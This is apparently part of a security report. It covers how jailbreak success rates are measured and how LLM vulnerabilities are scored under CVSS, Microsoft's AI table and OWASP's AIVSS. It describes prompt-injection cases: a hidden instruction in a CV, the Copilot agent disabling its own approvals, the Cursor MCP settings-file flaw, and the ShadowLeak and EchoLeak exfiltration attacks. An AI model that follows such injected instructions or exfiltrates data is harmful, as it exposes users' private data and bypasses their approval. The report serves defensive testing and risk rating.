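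An attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop for xAI's Grok 4.5, and one for the cyber domain alone cost $24. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its methods would cost more than $14,000.

The cost of finding a successful attack depends on how rarely attacks work and how much each attempt costs. For example, if one candidate attack in a thousand works and each costs ten cents to test, finding one costs about $100 on average. Cost is also useful when no jailbreak is found, because that result means little without knowing how hard somebody looked. The $14,000 figure indicates this, much as the number of attempts does for a count of zero.

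These figures, however, depend on FAR.AI's software and definitions. An attack that works on 70% of the requests doesn't count as universal, though it would be very useful to an attacker. FAR.AI says its headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and that for some models an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. If the estimates include the fees for using a model, an expensive model will look somewhat safer than a cheap one with the same weaknesses.

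The leaderboard also covers only jailbreaks for dangerous knowledge, so it doesn't estimate the cost of hiding a working instruction in a CV.

### How the count changes when somebody checks it

An automated judge's mistakes can change a result more than a hundred extra attempts do. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. During each attack, a scoring model rated every reply and flagged apparent successes. Three other models then checked the flagged replies, and Franco counted a success only if at least two of them classified the reply as harmful. In June 2026, the confirmed total was 1,620 for Opus 4.8 and 702 for Fable 5.

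Franco later replaced this panel. One of the three judges had confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged replies, so one more vote was nearly always enough to confirm a reply. The new panel had five models from five companies, and at least four models had to agree. With the same numbers of attempts, the total fell 19% to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and 12% to 620 for Fable 5. However, the count for one family of attacks on Fable 5 rose from 162 to 177.

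The gap between the scoring model and the panel was much larger. The revised study also covers a newer model, Fable 5.1. Across all three models tested, the panel read 6,840 flagged replies and confirmed 3,217, or 47%. The lowest confirmation rate was 15.5%, for one family of attacks on Opus 4.8. This implies that the scoring model had flagged about 2,150 of 4,346 attempts. A researcher who relied on the scoring model would have reported a success rate of 49%, whereas the panel's rate was under 8%.

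Even good judges used different thresholds for harm. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% harmful. Because Gemini rarely voted that a reply was harmful, most of the confirmed successes needed the votes of all four other judges. Franco kept every vote, so the success rates can be recalculated for any voting rule. The table uses two attack families that all three models faced, with 15,652 attempts on each model.

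| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest success rate under every judging rule. Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 if one judge's vote is enough to count a success, but stronger if three or more judges must agree. The same replies from Opus 4.8 give a success rate of 10% or 1% depending on the rule, so a rate means very little if the rule isn't reported with it.

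The panel read only flagged replies, so it could remove false successes but couldn't find successes that the scoring model had missed. A false alarm could also end an attack before it had a chance to succeed. For both reasons, the confirmed counts probably understate what the attacks could do. No one checked the panel against human readers on a large scale. Franco read a small sample of confirmed replies from Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth began with a refusal or a disclaimer and then usually supplied the requested material anyway. A tester who reads only the first line of a reply would misjudge these replies.

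Researchers can check a judge against human labels before using it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test of six candidate judges on 100 prompts and replies that three experts had labelled. The researchers chose the judge that least often mistook a harmless reply for a jailbreak. That is a sensible priority for showing that an attack works, but missed jailbreaks matter more when a developer is testing whether a repair holds.

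### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues showed that a comparison between systems can be invalid if the systems get unequal numbers of attempts or if the judge errs differently on each. Tests in 2026 found other, less obvious problems.

The models Franco tested differed in how often they replied. In the shared set, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that replies less often can have a lower attack success rate. Under one method, in which an attacking model uses the target's replies to search for a better prompt, the success rate was 8.52% for Opus 4.8 and 5.02% for Fable 5. Among attempts that got a reply, the rates were 10.13% and 9.74%, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage came from its empty replies. Under a method that rewords the request once in a persuasive way,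 Fable 5 kept its advantage, with a success rate of 0.69% among attempts that got a reply, compared with 3.07% for Opus 4.8.

The silent cases belong in a count of how often harmful text comes out, because silence protects people too, but not in a test of whether the model's judgement improved. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models, so Franco can't say how much of Fable 5.1's higher rate is due to Fable 5.1 itself.

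Two attack success rates can also measure different things. Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts against its browser agent in each test environment and reported the share of all attacks that succeeded, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If there were 100 environments, that would be 140 successes, which could all be in two environments or be spread across all 100. An attacker with 100 attempts could therefore succeed in anywhere from 2% to 100% of the environments. The system card's 63% for the same model is the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so comparing it with the 1.4% doesn't show that browsing is 45 times safer.

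Attack success depends on the setting as well as the model. The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 was 0% in a restricted coding environment and 78.6% in a graphical interface. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an attacker who adapted to the model's responses succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. Opus 4.6 had the lower rate in coding, but a reader can't tell from these figures whether the newer model is worse or the attacks improved.

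Gray Swan's tracker and Anthropic's system cards also differ slightly. Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts in July, and Anthropic says Opus 5.5 does as well or better. In December, though, the Claude models ranked behind Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 2.5%. The difference is small and could be chance, or Gray Swan may have added attacks since July. Rankings among models this close don't yet mean much.

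### What this means for a tester with ten attempts

Ten attempts are too few to check a claim like the one for Opus 5. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is no higher than 0.2% takes about 1,500 attempts without a success. A tester who reports 0 of 10 has tested one attack only briefly, so they can't say that the application is as safe as the model's system card implies.

Stopping at ten attempts also misses many cases in which a later attempt would succeed. In the Opus 4.5 series, the attacker had succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, so nearly half of the successful cases needed more than ten attempts. A rough extrapolation from those two figures, using the method of Feng and colleagues, gives about 79% after 1,000 attempts, although two points are not much to fit a curve to.

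Successes are more informative. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance of three or more successes in ten attempts is about one in a million. A tester who gets 3 of 10 against an application that runs on Opus 5 has probably found an attack much stronger than the benchmark's average, or a weakness that the application's developers added. The tester may also have wrongly counted some replies as successes, and can rule this out by reading all three in full. After that check, a low average in the system card is no reason for the developer to dismiss the finding, because the average describes other attacks.

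## Which severity scales are in use, and how do they work?

The most widely used severity scale is CVSS, which calculates a score from eleven ratings of a vulnerability. Microsoft has a table for AI systems that assigns a named severity level directly from an attack's effect. OWASP is drafting AIVSS, which takes a CVSS score and raises it if the vulnerable system is an AI agent. The same finding can get different severity levels on different scales, so readers need to know which scale a report used to interpret its ratings.

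### The CVSS base metrics

CVSS 4.0 has four groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the vulnerability itself, wherever it occurs. A threat metric records whether attackers are already using it. Environmental metrics adjust the result for one organisation, and supplemental metrics add information without changing the score. Vendors and databases normally publish only base scores. FIRST wants them to label these scores CVSS-B so that readers don't mistake them for CVSS-BTE scores, which also cover threat and environment.

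Suppose an applicant uploads a CV to the recruitment tool, and the CV contains a hidden instruction. When a recruiter later asks the tool to compare candidates, it reads the CV and emails the contents of its own mailbox to the applicant. A tester could rate this injection as follows.

| Base metric | What it measures | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be: network, adjacent, local or physical | Network | Applicants upload CVs over the internet |
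| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must get round a built-in defence | Low | The tool has no injection filter |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Whether success depends on conditions such as a race between two operations | None | The tool reads every CV in the same way |
| Privileges Required (PR) | The access an attacker needs beforehand | None | Anyone can apply for a job |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must do something | Passive | The recruiter only uses the tool normally |
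| Confidentiality (VC) | Loss of secrecy in the vulnerable system | High | The attacker gets the whole mailbox |
| Integrity (VI) | Unauthorised changes to its data | None | The mailbox data stays as it was |
| Availability (VA) | Loss of service | None | The tool keeps working |
| Subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | The same three kinds of damage to other systems | None for all three | The damage stops at the tool |

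Several of these ratings depend on details that the report must include. If a victim opened the same CV in a desktop program, the attack vector would be Local, because FIRST uses that rating for attacks that trick someone into opening a malicious document. An account that anyone can create for free doesn't count as a privilege, so a public chatbot with open registration is still rated None for Privileges Required. Confidentiality is High if the attacker gets all the protected data, or gets only some of it but the loss is serious, as with an administrator's password. It is Low if the attacker can't control which data is disclosed and the loss does no serious harm.

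The rating also depends on which components count as part of the vulnerable system. FIRST counts a component that serves only one system as part of that system, so the tool's own mailbox is part of the tool. If the hidden instruction could also reach the company's shared file store, the loss of those files would count as damage to a subsequent system.

The tester then writes the ratings as a vector string, in a fixed order. The string starts with the CVSS version and the ratings for the attack itself (CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P). The ratings for damage to the tool (/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N) and then to other systems (/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N) follow without a space.

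A CVSS vector string that omits a base metric or lists the metrics out of order is invalid. FIRST requires anyone who publishes CVSS data to give the string as well as the score. A reader who disagrees with one rating can then change its letter in the string and recalculate the score.

### From the vector to the score

CVSS version 3.1 calculates the score with a formula. For version 4.0, FIRST grouped about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets of similar severity, then used experts' comparisons to rank the sets and spread them across the range of scores. To score a combination, a person or an online calculator looks up the score of its set and adjusts it slightly for differences within the set.

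Six properties determine the set. For the CV injection, they are:

- Attacker's access (vector, privileges and interaction): the middle of three levels, because the attack works over the network without an account but somebody has to use the tool.
- Complexity and requirements: the more severe of two levels.
- Damage to the vulnerable system: the middle of three levels, because confidentiality is High but integrity isn't.
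- Damage to other systems: the least severe of three levels.
- Exploit maturity, which is the threat metric: the most severe of three levels, because a scorer without information has to assume that attacks are happening.
- Damage weighed by the organisation's needs: the more severe of two levels, because CVSS also assumes by default that confidentiality matters greatly to the organisation.

The resulting score is 7.1. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical, so the finding is rated high. If the tool read each new CV automatically, the user interaction metric would change to None and the score would rise to 8.7, which is still high.

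Environmental metrics let an organisation replace any base rating with its own. The firm that uses the tool only on its own staff's documents could change Privileges Required from None to Low, because an attacker would need a staff account, and Confidentiality from High to Low, because the firm's network blocks unknown addresses. The score would fall to about 5, which is medium.

### What version 4.0 changed

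FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023. Its most important change for language-model applications is that scorers now rate damage to the vulnerable system and to subsequent systems separately. These ratings replace version 3.1's Scope metric, which recorded whether an attack affected anything beyond the vulnerable component. Separate ratings suit an agent with access to a customer database, an email server and a payment system, because an attack can harm those systems without damaging the agent.

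In version 4.0, FIRST also split version 3.1's Attack Complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker must get round, and the new Attack Requirements metric covers other conditions that happen to make an attack harder. User Interaction used to be either None or Required. Version 4.0 divides Required into Passive, for a victim who is simply using the system, and Active, for one who has to do something specific, such as dismissing a security warning. Most indirect prompt injections are probably Passive, since the victim only asks an assistant to read something.

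The threat metrics were previously called "temporal" metrics. *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes the new version as simpler and clearer. The supplemental metrics are new. One, Automatable, records whether an attacker can automate the whole attack against many targets. Another, Value Density, distinguishes a weakness in one person's email client from one in a central email server.

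The metrics and the calculation method both changed between versions 3.1 and 4.0, so scores for the same flaw can fall in different bands, as they did for the Amazon package. Version 2 scores are even harder to compare because, according to NVD, that version had no critical band and everything from 7.0 to 10.0 was high.

### Microsoft's table for AI systems

Microsoft added AI to its existing severity rules in August 2023. The levels are critical, important, moderate and low, and assigning one doesn't require calculating a score. According to Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, severity depends mainly on whether an attack can affect other people. If an attacker manipulates a reply that only the attacker sees, Microsoft doesn't treat this as a vulnerability within the scope of these rules.

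The Microsoft table, as it stood in November 2024, rates these findings:

| Finding | Severity |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection that exfiltrates another user's data or performs privileged actions for that user, with no interaction | Critical |
| The same, but the victim has to click at least once | Important |
| Prompt injection that only changes the output | Content-related issue |
| Extracting other users' inputs | Important if the inputs are confidential, otherwise low |
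| Extracting the system prompt | Not in scope |
| Copying the model by querying it | Critical if the model is confidential, important if its classification is "general", low if it is public |
| Reconstructing training data | Important if the data is confidential, moderate if "general", low if public |
| Poisoning the model during training | Critical if the model affects other users, low if it affects only the attacker |

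Microsoft assesses findings classed as "content-related issue" separately, under its principles for responsible AI, so the label is not a low severity level. Its security team also considers how easy an attack is, so the table is only a guide.

Under this table, the CV injection is critical if the tool reads new CVs automatically and important if the recruiter has to click on something malicious first. It is harder to rate if the recruiter asks an ordinary question, because Microsoft distinguishes only between no interaction and some, while CVSS has a Passive rating for this case. Automatic reading raises the CVSS score from 7.1 to 8.7, both of which are high, but moves the finding up a whole level on Microsoft's scale.

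Microsoft does not count a revealed system prompt as a vulnerability, however confidential the prompt is, whereas the OpsTree REMS record does. Microsoft's exclusion is reasonable if developers follow MITRE's advice and keep secrets out of the prompt. If a prompt does contain a password, the tester should show what an attacker can do with the password and report that effect.

Microsoft's table covers only weaknesses that are specific to AI. If someone steals a model's weights from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft uses its older rules for information disclosure. The table has no row for code execution either, so a tester who gets an assistant to run commands also needs the older rules.

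Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) had already listed data poisoning, model stealing and similar threats for Microsoft's engineers. Their list describes the business risks but gives no severity levels, and now refers readers to the newer table for those.

### OWASP's AIVSS

In version 0.8 of AIVSS, from March 2026, OWASP starts from the idea that an agent's abilities can make an ordinary flaw worse. An SQL injection in a reporting tool exposes data. In an agent that can also interpret the data and email it to a competitor, the same flaw does more damage. A scorer measures this by rating ten properties of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. OWASP's criteria for the ratings could give the recruitment tool these values:

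| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It sends email without anyone's approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can read CVs and use email, but not much else |
| Language | 1 | Text in ordinary language decides which tools it uses |
| Context | 0.5 | It considers only CVs and its mailbox |
| Non-determinism | 1 | Its behaviour varies and it has weak safeguards |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Its logs are incomplete |
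| Persistence | 0.5 | It remembers things only within a session |
| Identity | 0 | It always uses the same account |
| Multi-agent | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own settings or code |

The factors add up to 5. OWASP's formula uses this sum to close part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

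AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. OWASP set the default as high as 0.97 because a prompt injection is usually plain text, so turning a demonstration into an attack takes very little work. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

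For the CV injection, AIVSS adds an uplift of (10 − 7.1) × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 1.41, to the CVSS score of 7.1. The resulting score is 8.5 with no defences. Partial defences lower it to 7.1, and strong defences lower it to 5.7, which is medium.

OWASP describes the CVSS score as the floor, but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum, so an application with strong defences can score below it. OWASP says the 0.67 value is provisional and may change with experience.

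The formula changes scores most for flaws that look minor. When a CVSS score of 2.1 becomes an AIVSS score of 7.1, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or memory, before spending much effort on the flaw itself. This is sensible and consistent with David C's advice.

The AIVSS formula adds very little to CVSS scores that are already near 10. In one of OWASP's own examples, an attacker types malicious instructions into a public agent, which then infects internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52, and the AIVSS score is 9.9. The example also rates User Interaction as Active, although nobody except the attacker does anything. Under FIRST's definition the rating should be None, which would raise the CVSS score to 10.0, and the agent's abilities would then have no effect on the AIVSS score.

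AIVSS scores may also be too similar to help set priorities. In seven of OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, but the AIVSS scores range only from 8.9 to 10.0, and six of the seven are critical. OWASP tells readers to treat scores within one band as equivalent, so for those six the calculation removes most of the differences that CVSS showed. The examples assume highly autonomous agents with no effective defences, so a real organisation's findings would probably vary more.

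OWASP correctly warns that the scores are ordinal, so they show an order but the step from 5 to 6 needn't equal the step from 9 to 10, and it tells readers not to average them. But its own formula subtracts and multiplies CVSS scores, which makes sense only if the steps are equal. Although the result isn't a measurement, it is a reasonable way of turning expert opinion into a number.

AIVSS is still a draft. It was at version 0.8 in early July 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, whose author is a founding member of the AIVSS project.

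### OWASP's older method

OWASP also has an older method for web applications, the Risk Rating Methodology, which people often describe as "likelihood times impact". The tester scores each factor from 0 to 9. Eight factors, such as the attacker's skill and how easy the weakness is to find, concern likelihood. Others concern technical impact, such as loss of confidentiality, or business impact, such as financial damage. The tester then averages each group. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high.

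A grid then combines the likelihood and impact results, without multiplying them. High impact gives a critical rating if the likelihood is high, a high rating if it is medium, and a medium rating if it is low. The firm that accepts CVs from strangers and the firm that uses only staff documents would therefore get different ratings for the same weakness. This difference is useful to the firms, but an outside tester often doesn't know enough about them to choose the numbers.

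Averaging can also hide serious harm. An attack that takes every message in a mailbox might score 9 for confidentiality and 1 for each of the other three technical factors, which averages to 3, the lowest medium score. A tester can avoid this by using the business factors, which take priority when the information needed to rate them is available.

### The case against fixing by score

Many organisations with hundreds of open findings fix those with the highest CVSS scores first. Resilient Cyber argues that this is a mistake, because a base score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can reach the system or how much the business depends on it. It cites research published by the ACM, a computing society, that found choosing by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

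One alternative is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can reduce risk as much as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the work. But EPSS covers only vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier, and a weakness in one company's own chatbot usually doesn't have one. It also doesn't account for what the affected system does for a particular organisation.

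Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is another alternative, based on a decision tree. An organisation answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and how much control it gives them. Each question has two or three possible answers, and each combination of answers leads to an action, such as repairing the system immediately or waiting for the next routine update. Because SSVC doesn't add up points, a reader can see which answer made the repair urgent. Two organisations can reach different decisions about the same flaw. The OWASP team is working on a version for AI agents, to use alongside AIVSS.

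The US government has moved in this direction. On 10 June 2026, CISA, its cybersecurity agency, published a binding order for federal agencies, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). The agency's announcement, from CISA (2026), describes it as requiring agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly while deferring action on lower-risk ones. ExecutiveGov lists the four criteria that determine how urgent a repair is:

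- whether the public can reach the affected system
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit
- how much control a successful attacker gains

The new order replaces two earlier ones, only one of which based its deadlines on severity scores. That one, from 2019, covered only internet-facing systems and gave agencies 15 days to fix critical vulnerabilities and 30 days to fix high ones. The other, which SecurityWeek says accompanied the exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue in 2021, set deadlines according to whether a flaw was in the catalogue. Resilient Cyber describes the new order as replacing CVSS with SSVC. This is a fair description of the criteria, since all four correspond to questions in SSVC, but it exaggerates how much agencies had relied on scores.

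Companies outside government don't have to follow CISA's directive, but its acting director strongly encouraged them to adopt similar policies, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, is making its own matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026, so a company that sells a cloud-based assistant to federal agencies will probably have to follow them.

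The four criteria also work for most LLM findings, though the second needs some adaptation. A prompt injection in a company's own application won't appear in CISA's catalogue, so the company has to check its logs for signs that somebody has already exploited it. The other three are easier to apply. For the CV injection, the public can reach the tool, an applicant could send the same file to every company that uses it, and the attacker gets access to the mailbox but not control of the server.

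### Why a common scale is still useful

The Resilient Cyber article still supports a shared severity scale for jailbreaks, like the one Anthropic has proposed, because vendors, customers and regulators need a way to discuss how bad a weakness is. It says that incompatible ratings wasted effort before CVSS became standard, and predicts the same if each AI company and regulator invents its own. It favors having OWASP or another independent body maintain the scale, rather than the companies whose models are rated. The author's role in AIVSS gives him an interest in that outcome, but the concern about companies rating themselves is still reasonable.

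A decision tree such as SSVC gives a result for one organisation, so "fix immediately" at a bank doesn't tell a hospital how serious the flaw is. SSVC also depends on information about each vulnerability that, according to Resilient Cyber, is still incomplete. A CVSS vector can supply some of that information. The Automatable metric in version 4.0 covers the same thing as CISA's third criterion, and the impact metrics help with the fourth.

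The tester and the application's owner therefore need different things from a rating. The tester can describe the attack in a CVSS vector string and give the version and score, which others can check. The owner knows which systems are public, what data they hold and whether anyone has tried the attack, so the owner can better decide what to repair first.

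## When are code execution and data exfiltration rated critical?

Code execution is normally critical if text from an outsider can cause commands to run on someone else's machine without anyone approving them. Data exfiltration is normally critical if an outsider can take another person's confidential data without that person clicking on anything. Published scores follow these rules only loosely. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a flaw in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, a score of 9.3, while NVD gave it 7.5. A flaw in the code editor Cursor has scores of 8.5 and 9.8. Each gap comes from different ratings on two or three metrics, so a tester should report the facts that decide them.

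### What determines the severity of code execution

The severity of code execution depends on whose machine runs the code and what the code can reach from there. Running code is often a normal feature. A chatbot that analyses spreadsheets may write a short program and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the rest of the system. If a user gets the chatbot to run a different program that can reach only the user's own files, nobody loses anything.

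Microsoft rates code execution under its older rules. Under those for Windows, code execution on a server is critical if an anonymous attacker can cause it and important if the attacker needs an account. Escaping from a virtual machine to its host computer is critical, but escaping from the lighter container around a Windows Store app is only important. Under the rules for online services, the rating depends on whether the attacker crosses from one customer's area into another's. Code execution that does so without a login is critical, while the compromise of a system that handles only the current user's data is important.

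A sandbox helps only if it holds nothing valuable. If it contains a password for the company's cloud account, the attacker can copy it and use it elsewhere without escaping the sandbox. A coding assistant may have no sandbox. Cato Networks (2025) points out that Cursor runs with the developer's privileges, so an attacker who controls its agent can probably read the same source code and use the same stored keys. A tester should list the credentials an attacker could reach, without using them.

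The rating also depends on whether a person has to approve the action. Under its Windows rules, Microsoft rates a compromise critical if it happens without warnings or prompts, and important if it involves a prompt or "extensive" user action. Clicking through decision dialogs counts as extensive, but clicking a link in an email or opening a file does not. Microsoft doesn't consider how good the prompt is or how likely people are to click through it.

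The rule is easy to apply, but it is lenient on coding agents, which may ask for approval dozens of times a day. Still, a weak approval prompt is better than none. According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot's chat extension and could reliably trick even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4. He concluded that developers still need to monitor the model's actions carefully. Testers should also check that refusing a request stops the action, because in Cursor it didn't.

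Finally, the attacker's text may need the victim's help to reach the agent. An email or a public bug report can arrive without that help, but a developer has to be persuaded to download a malicious project. If the attacker has to type the text into their own session, the code can harm others only if it runs on a shared machine.

### GitHub Copilot: a high score that could have been critical

GitHub Copilot is an AI coding assistant that works inside Microsoft's programming tools. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how the assistant's agent could write files in a developer's project without asking. One project setting turned off all approval requests. Text planted in source code, a web page, a bug report or a tool's reply could make the agent change that setting and then run commands on the developer's machine. Rehberger reported the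 flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft reproduced it and released a fix in August. Two other researchers also found it.

Microsoft rates the flaw "Important", with a CVSS score of 7.8, in an advisory that GCVE republishes as *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025). All three impact metrics are High, the attack is low in complexity and needs no privileges, and Scope is Unchanged. Attack Vector (Local) and User Interaction (Required) keep the score out of the critical band. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, changing the vector to Network would raise the score to 8.8, changing the interaction to None would raise it to 8.4, and changing both would raise it to 9.8.

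Microsoft says it chose Local because the attack happens on the local machine, and that "remote" in the flaw's title describes where the attacker is. It counts user interaction because the developer has to trigger the attacker's text in the application. Both ratings fit a poisoned file that the developer opens, since FIRST uses Local for malicious documents. They fit less well if the agent fetches a web page or bug report itself. Microsoft chose Network for a later code-execution flaw in Copilot and Visual Studio Code, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-64660* (2025). That flaw scored only 8.0 because the attacker also needed low privileges.

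There is a good case that the 7.8 flaw is critical under Microsoft's Windows rules, which rate a flaw by the worse outcome if it can combine with intended behaviour to cause something worse. Changing a settings file is only tampering, but combined with the intended setting that turns off approvals, it allows code execution. Asking a coding assistant about a project is also an ordinary action with no warning attached. However, the developer still has to expose the assistant to the attacker's text, which may be why Microsoft chose the lower level.

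The advisory also gives a lower "temporal" score of 6.8 (medium), partly because Microsoft rated the exploit as unproven. NVD's entry, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, links to Rehberger's post and labels it "Exploit". If Microsoft had recognised a working demonstration, the temporal score would have been 7.0 (high). It is therefore worth checking which of the two scores a report quotes and whether anyone has updated it.

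### Cursor: 8.5 or 9.8 for the same flaw

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In versions affected by CVE-2025-54135, the agent needed approval to change an existing hidden settings file but not to create a new one. One such file lists outside programs for Cursor to start through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools. If a project didn't have this file, injected text could make the agent create one that ran the attacker's commands.

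Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it on 7 July 2025. According to SC Media, they found that the command ran even if the developer rejected the agent's suggested edit, because the editor had already saved the edit. Cato Networks says version 1.3 fixed the problem, but the CVE record lists 1.3.9, so it is safer to rely on the later version.

GitHub issued the CVE record and scored the flaw, and NVD then scored it independently. The table lists both sets of ratings, from GCVE (2025), alongside Microsoft's for the two Copilot flaws. All four scores use CVSS 3.1 and rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as High.

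| Flaw | Scorer | Score | Attack Vector | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | User Interaction | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Microsoft | 7.8 | Local | Low | None | Required | Unchanged |
| Copilot and VS Code, CVE-2025-64660 | Microsoft | 8.0 | Network | Low | Low | Required | Unchanged |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | GitHub | 8.5 | Network | High | Low | None | Changed |
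| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | NVD | 9.8 | Network | Low | None | None | Unchanged |

Attack Complexity makes the most difference to GitHub's score of 8.5. Changing it from High to Low would raise the score to 9.9. Changing Privileges Required from Low to None would raise it to 9.0, the lowest critical score. GitHub rated Scope as Changed, and the score would be 7.5 if Scope were Unchanged.

GitHub probably chose High because the flaw needs help from a second weakness. Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, describes an attack "chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". That reasoning is fair, since the missing approval check causes no harm until injected text reaches the agent. But developers can't rule out an injection when an agent reads outside text, so NVD's Low seems to describe the real product better. A tester can avoid the argument by demonstrating and scoring the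 whole chain.

The CVE record also contains an arithmetic error. The CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) gives GitHub's score as 8.6, and SecurityWeek and Cato Networks both repeat it. The formula and NVD's entry both give 8.5 for GitHub's vector. The difference doesn't change the severity band here, but it could for a score near the edge of a band, and readers can catch the error only if the report includes the vector.

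The Copilot and Cursor flaws had nearly the same effect. In both, an agent that the developer was using rewrote its own settings and then ran commands with the developer's privileges. Microsoft counted that use as user interaction, but GitHub and NVD did not. The difference between 7.8 and 9.8 is therefore due more to the scorers than to the flaws. CISA assessed both flaws identically, with no known exploitation, an attack that can't be fully automated, and total technical impact.

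The 2026 flaw that best fits the critical criteria is the August one in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, which let a crafted prompt run code without the required approval. It is rated critical under CVSS 4.0 but only high under CVSS 3.1.

### What determines the severity of data exfiltration

An attacker can steal data through an LLM application only if the application has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can write, and has some way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. The severity depends mostly on the application's access to private data and its means of sending data out.

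A tester has to state who owns the exposed data and how sensitive it is. Microsoft's rules for online services class customer data, payment data and software tokens as highly confidential, private source code as confidential, internal material that would do little harm if exposed as general, and material anyone may see as public. Exposing another customer's sensitive data is rated critical. If an ordinary employee reads material meant for a manager in the same company, the severity is rated important. Leaking non-sensitive data is rated moderate or low.

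The route out of the system often decides how much the victim has to do:

- A link in the assistant's reply can carry private data in its address, but somebody has to click on it.
- An image can carry data in the same way, and the victim's browser may request the image automatically.
- A tool call can send the data directly, for example by opening a web page whose address contains it.
- An outgoing message, such as an email from the recruitment tool, can carry a whole document.

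ShadowLeak, an attack on OpenAI's Deep Research agent, used a tool call to send out data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an email with hidden instructions that told the agent to find sensitive messages in the victim's Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained them. OpenAI's servers, not the victim's browser, made the request. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

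The amount of data that leaves in one attempt matters less than testers tend to expect. An image address holds less than an email attachment, but it can still carry an access token, which Microsoft places in its highest class. CVSS also rates the loss of a few very sensitive items as High. Whether the attacker can choose the data matters more than the amount. An injection that searches a mailbox for passwords is much more serious than one that returns a random sentence from it, even if both send the same number of characters.

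### EchoLeak, metric by metric

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how an outsider could use it to steal that material. The attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other documents, followed the instructions and put private data into an address that led to the attacker's server.

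Ravia's team at Aim Labs built several versions of the attack. One produced a link that the victim had to click. A second used an image that the browser loaded automatically, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A third sent the image request through a Microsoft service that Copilot's page already trusted, so the victim had to do nothing special. Under Microsoft's AI table, the first two are important and the third is critical, though all three use the same injection. A tester who stops after the first success may therefore report too low a severity.

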